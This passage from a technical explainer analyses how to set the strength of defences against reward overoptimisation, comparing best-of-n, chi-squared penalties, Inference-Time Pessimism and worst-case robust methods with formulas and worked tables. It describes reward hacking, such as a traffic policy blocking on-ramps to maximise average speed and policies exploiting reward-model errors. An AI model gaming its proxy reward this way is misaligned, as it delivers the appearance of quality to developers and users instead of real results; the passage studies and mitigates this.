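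Best-of-Tails has its own versions of both failures. Many responses to an easy question may score near the maximum because they are good, and the method then becomes more cautious unnecessarily, though this does little harm when most of the available responses are good. On a harder prompt, only a few responses may score well, so κ̂ is low and the method favours them more strongly. This helps if those responses are correct, but does harm if they score well only because of an error in the reward model.

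## Can the strength be calculated from the reward model's error?

Several papers give formulas for the right strength, and these come close in the worked example. But each formula needs a measure of how much the proxy reward differs from the true reward, which a developer without gold labels does not know. Estimating this difference from accuracy on preference pairs can make the defence much too strong or much too weak.

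### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars behave like human drivers, but a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

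They measure the proxy's quality by r, its correlation with the true reward on the reference policy's responses. From r alone they derive a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains.

The derivation starts by standardising both rewards, subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations under the reference policy π₀. The standardised proxy P and true reward T then each have mean 0 and variance 1 under π₀, and the mean of P · T is r. The difference P − rT therefore has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

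Now let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), as in importance sampling. Because P − rT averages zero under π₀,

average of P − rT under π = average of (w − 1)(P − rT) under π₀.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the square root of the average of (P − rT)². The average of (w − 1)² under π₀ is the chi-squared divergence, χ². So the right-hand side is at most √χ² · √(1 − r²), and rearranging gives

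average of T under π ≥ (1/r) · [average of P under π − √(1 − r²) · √χ²].

The left side is the true gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations. To make the right side as large as possible, the developer maximises the average proxy reward minus λ · √χ², with

λ = σ · √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under π₀. This weight adjusts automatically to the scale of the rewards. The factor √(1 − r²) falls slowly as the proxy improves, from 0.87 at r = 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

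The guarantee holds for any true reward with that correlation, but it can be too weak to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards, but the lower limit never rises above zero. In these cases, part of the proxy's error falls on prompts where the reference policy gives only one response. That error lowers r, although no policy can exploit it.

### The rule in the worked example

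In the worked example, the proxy is the percentile u and the true reward is u − 0.5u⁹. Their correlation r is 0.945, so √(1 − r²) is 0.326. For best-of-n, the standardised proxy gain is √3 · (n − 1)/(n + 1), and √χ² is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). The table gives the guaranteed gain converted back into units of true reward.

| n | Standardised proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
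| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.095 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.163 | 0.196 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 0.182 | 0.207 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 0.185 | 0.204 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 2.69 | 0.159 | 0.171 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 5.59 | −0.035 | 0.096 |

The guarantee is highest at n = 8, so the rule picks 8. The true best is 6, but choosing 8 loses only 2 per cent of the possible gain. The rule does as well when the errors change. If true reward is u − u⁹, r falls to 0.70 and the rule picks 4, where the best is 3. If true reward is u − 0.5u⁹⁹, r is 0.993 and the rule picks 17, where the best is 15.

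These examples are favourable to the rule because the inequality is tightest when the proxy's error grows in step with w, and here both rise steeply towards the top of the ranking. If the errors were spread evenly over all responses, the rule would still prescribe the same caution for the same r, although none would be needed.

### How the experiments set the weight

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings, including one where a language model was trained against a small reward model and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. They tried λ = c · σ for values of c from 1 down to 0.01, or to 0.0001 for the language model, and reported the true reward at the best weight, rather than calculating a single weight from r. Under the formula, c = 1 corresponds to a proxy with no correlation, and c = 0.01 to one with a correlation of 0.99995.

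For the language model, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The chi-squared penalty also tended to work over a wider range of weights. In the other four settings, the researchers trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how much improvement was possible. They did not do this for the language model because, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit the larger reward model too.

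Their results also show that a good weight is not enough if the penalty is on the wrong quantity. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose together pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes to individual actions scored −73,400 at the best weight they tried, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. A penalty on changes to the whole pattern of states and actions reached −47,600. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response, but they can differ for one that uses tools or holds a long conversation, because the outside world also affects what happens next.

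### Turning pair accuracy into a correlation

A developer might hope to get r from the share p of held-out preference pairs that the reward model orders correctly. If proxy and true rewards are jointly normal and the labels contain no mistakes, p is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, as in the noise model of Wen and colleagues. Solving for r gives

r = sin(π(p − 1/2)).

An accuracy of 70 per cent gives r = 0.59. The penalty factor is √(1 − r²) = sin(π(1 − p)), so it depends directly on the error rate, 1 − p.

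A proxy with only this kind of error needs no defence, but at 70 per cent accuracy the rule would still stop at n = 3.

A second problem is that mistakes in the labels distort the measured accuracy. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e) · p, and the developer has to solve for p before applying the conversion. The table makes this correction for a measured accuracy of 70 per cent and normally distributed scores.

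| Labels assumed wrong | Implied true accuracy | Implied r | √(1 − r²) | n the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 16 |
| 30% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | no limit |

Raising the assumed rate of label errors from 20 to 30 per cent changes the rule's choice from seven draws to no defence. A single rate is also only an approximation, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. Ignoring label errors makes the defence too strong. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the proxy in the worked example would appear to be 71 per cent accurate instead of 92.6 per cent, and the rule would pick n = 3, losing 16 per cent of the possible gain.

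Errors concentrated among the top scores have the opposite effect, because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, while correlation also depends on their size. With perfect labels, the worked example's 92.6 per cent accuracy converts to r = 0.973, above the true 0.945, and the rule gives n = 10, which loses only 5 per cent of the gain. If true reward is u − 0.5u⁹⁹, accuracy is 99 per cent and the conversion gives a penalty factor about a quarter of the right size. The rule then gives n of about 45, when the best is 15, and 13 per cent of the gain is lost.

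The result is much worse when errors are rare but very large. Suppose true reward equals u except in the top 0.1 per cent of responses, where it is u − 11, or about −10. The proxy still orders 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly. Converting that accuracy to a correlation leads to n = 133, where true reward is −0.38, far below the reference policy's 0.49. A developer who knew that the actual correlation is only 0.61 would pick n = 3 and get a true reward of 0.72, not far from the best possible 0.80.

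### Inference-Time Pessimism

A related formula uses the size of the reward model's error on a given prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose Inference-Time Pessimism, which applies a chi-squared penalty with weight β when choosing among sampled responses. It gives each response the weight

max(0, (proxy reward − threshold)/β),

with the threshold set so that the weights average 1. The method then goes through the draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. For four draws, the chance of returning each is as follows.

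| β | Threshold | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 | −0.45 | 34% | 26% | 24% | 16% |

A large β spreads the choice over many responses, while a small β returns the top-scoring one, as best-of-n does. This method improves on best-of-n because β controls how cautious it is, and n controls only the amount of computation. With β fixed, the guaranteed quality does not fall as n grows.

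The ideal β depends on two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and true rewards on the reference policy's responses. The other is the coverage C, which measures how rare good responses are. If the developer wants to match a policy that picks at random from the best tenth of responses, C is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that the true reward lost, compared with that policy, is at most a constant times

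ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. They balance at β = ε/√C. More caution is needed when the reward model is less accurate, and less when good responses are rarer, since the policy has to move further to reach them. Up to constants, no method that relies on the same reward model can guarantee a smaller loss. In the same analysis, the best n for best-of-n grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3).

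In the worked example, ε is 0.115. The best β is about 0.084, which gives a true reward of 0.673, slightly more than the 0.657 of best-of-6. With a coverage C of 4, the formula gives a β of 0.057, for a true reward of 0.670. A C of 100 still gives a true reward of 0.620, so a rough guess at the coverage is good enough here. The estimate of ε matters more, since underestimating it tenfold with C at 4 would reduce the true reward to 0.595. The formula also leaves out an unknown constant factor, so it cannot be expected to give the best β exactly.

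Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ε and C may be unknown. On a maths problem, C could be one divided by the share of sampled answers that are correct, but calculating that share requires an answer key. In their experiments on maths and multiple-choice questions, they tried a range of β and compared the value that gave the highest accuracy with best-of-n at 8,192 draws. They needed the correct answers to identify that value.

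Compared with best-of-n, their method helped most with the weakest reward model. On GSM8K with a Phi-3-Mini policy, it raised accuracy by 0.9 per cent relative to the reference policy, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6 per cent. With a stronger reward model and a Mistral policy, it raised accuracy by 53 per cent and best-of-n by 64 per cent. A small enough β would have matched best-of-n, so the range they tried probably didn't go low enough. They found that the method reduced overoptimisation across a range of β, but that avoiding it entirely typically required tuning.

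### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Another approach is to define a set of reward functions, any of which might be the true one, and train the policy to do well on whichever gives it the lowest score. The size of the set controls the strength of the defence.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the set of all rewards with correlation r to the proxy. They solve for the worst one exactly, which gives a tighter version of the earlier guarantee. If m is the standardised proxy gain, the true gain is at least

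r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The m² term appears because part of the policy's movement follows the proxy, and the correlation determines how much true reward that part brings. The worst case applies only to the rest of the movement. In the worked example, this formula picks n = 7 and guarantees a gain of 0.205. The actual gain is 0.206.

Liu and colleagues treat r as a hyperparameter, with a smaller value for more robustness and a larger one for more trust in the proxy. The choice matters as much as before, since with r at 0.59 instead of 0.945, the formula picks n = 2 and gives up 39 per cent of the possible gain. Across five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also offer a version for when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version shows which weights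 would be most damaging, so a developer can at least judge whether the worst case is believable.

In the Wasserstein method of Wang and colleagues, the size of the set is the radius δ, the total error allowed over all responses to a prompt. Suppose there are three responses, with proxy rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. At δ = 0.1 the ideal policy always returns the top response. At δ = 0.5 it returns the top response 60 per cent of the time and the second-best 40 per cent of the time. At δ = 2 it returns all three, 45, 40 and 15 per cent of the time respectively.

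This makes it hard to set δ from a known error. A language model can produce so many different responses that even a tiny error on each would add up to an enormous total, and a policy trained with a radius that large would choose almost evenly among all possible texts. In practice, δ is therefore another parameter to tune, which is why a pilot run is needed.

The choice of worst-case objective also matters. Wang and colleagues tried the more common approach of maximising the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case regret, and the peak gold reward was only 0.79. Ordinary training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 1.20.

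### When pessimism cannot choose

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) proved in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that pessimism can also fail when the true reward has to be learned from labels. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the labels show which sampled responses are good. The pessimistic procedure considers every reward function that both fits these labels and rates at least one new candidate as good. It accepts a candidate only if all of those functions rate it as good.

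This works, for example, when the possible answers have a fixed order and, on each prompt, every answer up to some unknown point is good. The procedure then returns the earliest answer in the sample, which must be good if any answer in the sample is.

In the counterexample, each prompt has two possible answers, A and B. On every prompt but one, A is good and B may be good or bad. The roles are reversed on the remaining prompt, and nobody knows which one it is. For a prompt outside the training data, the labels are consistent with only A being good and with only B being good, so neither answer is certain to be good and the procedure cannot choose. But a developer who always picked A on new prompts would be wrong on at most one of them.

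Hanneke and colleagues show that this case can be learned using a tournament. The method trains a model to compare two responses, uses it to compare every pair of candidates, and returns the candidate with the most wins. If the model picks the good response whenever exactly one of the pair is good, every good response beats every bad one, so a bad response can't get the most wins.

The result applies to a strict form of pessimism, which gives a far-fetched possibility as much influence as a likely one. It does not contradict the guarantee for Inference-Time Pessimism, which assumes that the reward model's average error is already limited. But it means that considering every possibility is not a safe way to avoid estimating the error.

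### Measuring the error directly

The correlation r, the error ε and the radius δ all compare the proxy with the true reward, so the two developers with identical outputs but different users would need different inputs. For the developer whose users want exactly what the reward model measures, r is 1 and ε is 0, while for the other, r is 0.945 and ε is 0.115.

The developer could get r or ε from trusted ratings of the reference policy's ordinary responses, without rating outputs at every setting. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, if both rewards are on the same scale, r is at least 1 minus the ratio of ε² to the variance of the true reward. In the worked example this lower limit is 0.75. Using it as r gives n = 4, which loses 5 per cent of the possible gain.

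Noise in the ratings can distort this calculation too. Suppose true reward is the chance that a judge accepts a response. In the worked example, the proxy's correlation with single yes-or-no verdicts would be only 0.44, and the rule would give n = 3. To correct for this, the developer can have two judges rate each response independently, then divide 0.44 by the square root of the correlation between their verdicts, which is 0.21 here. The result is the true r, apart from rounding.

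Rare errors are harder to deal with because a random sample can miss them. In the example with disasters in the top 0.1 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no disasters 37 per cent of the time. The proxy would then match the ratings perfectly, and every formula would set the strength of the defence to zero.

For best-of-n, a developer with such ratings can also do better by using HedgeTune than by calculating r. In the worked example, HedgeTune finds the right answer, 6, from the same ratings, while the correlation rule gives 8. The formulas are more useful for a trained policy, because a few ordinary ratings would dominate any reweighted estimate of its quality. But the developer still has to estimate the policy's χ², and a random sample of responses can easily miss the few that contribute most to χ².
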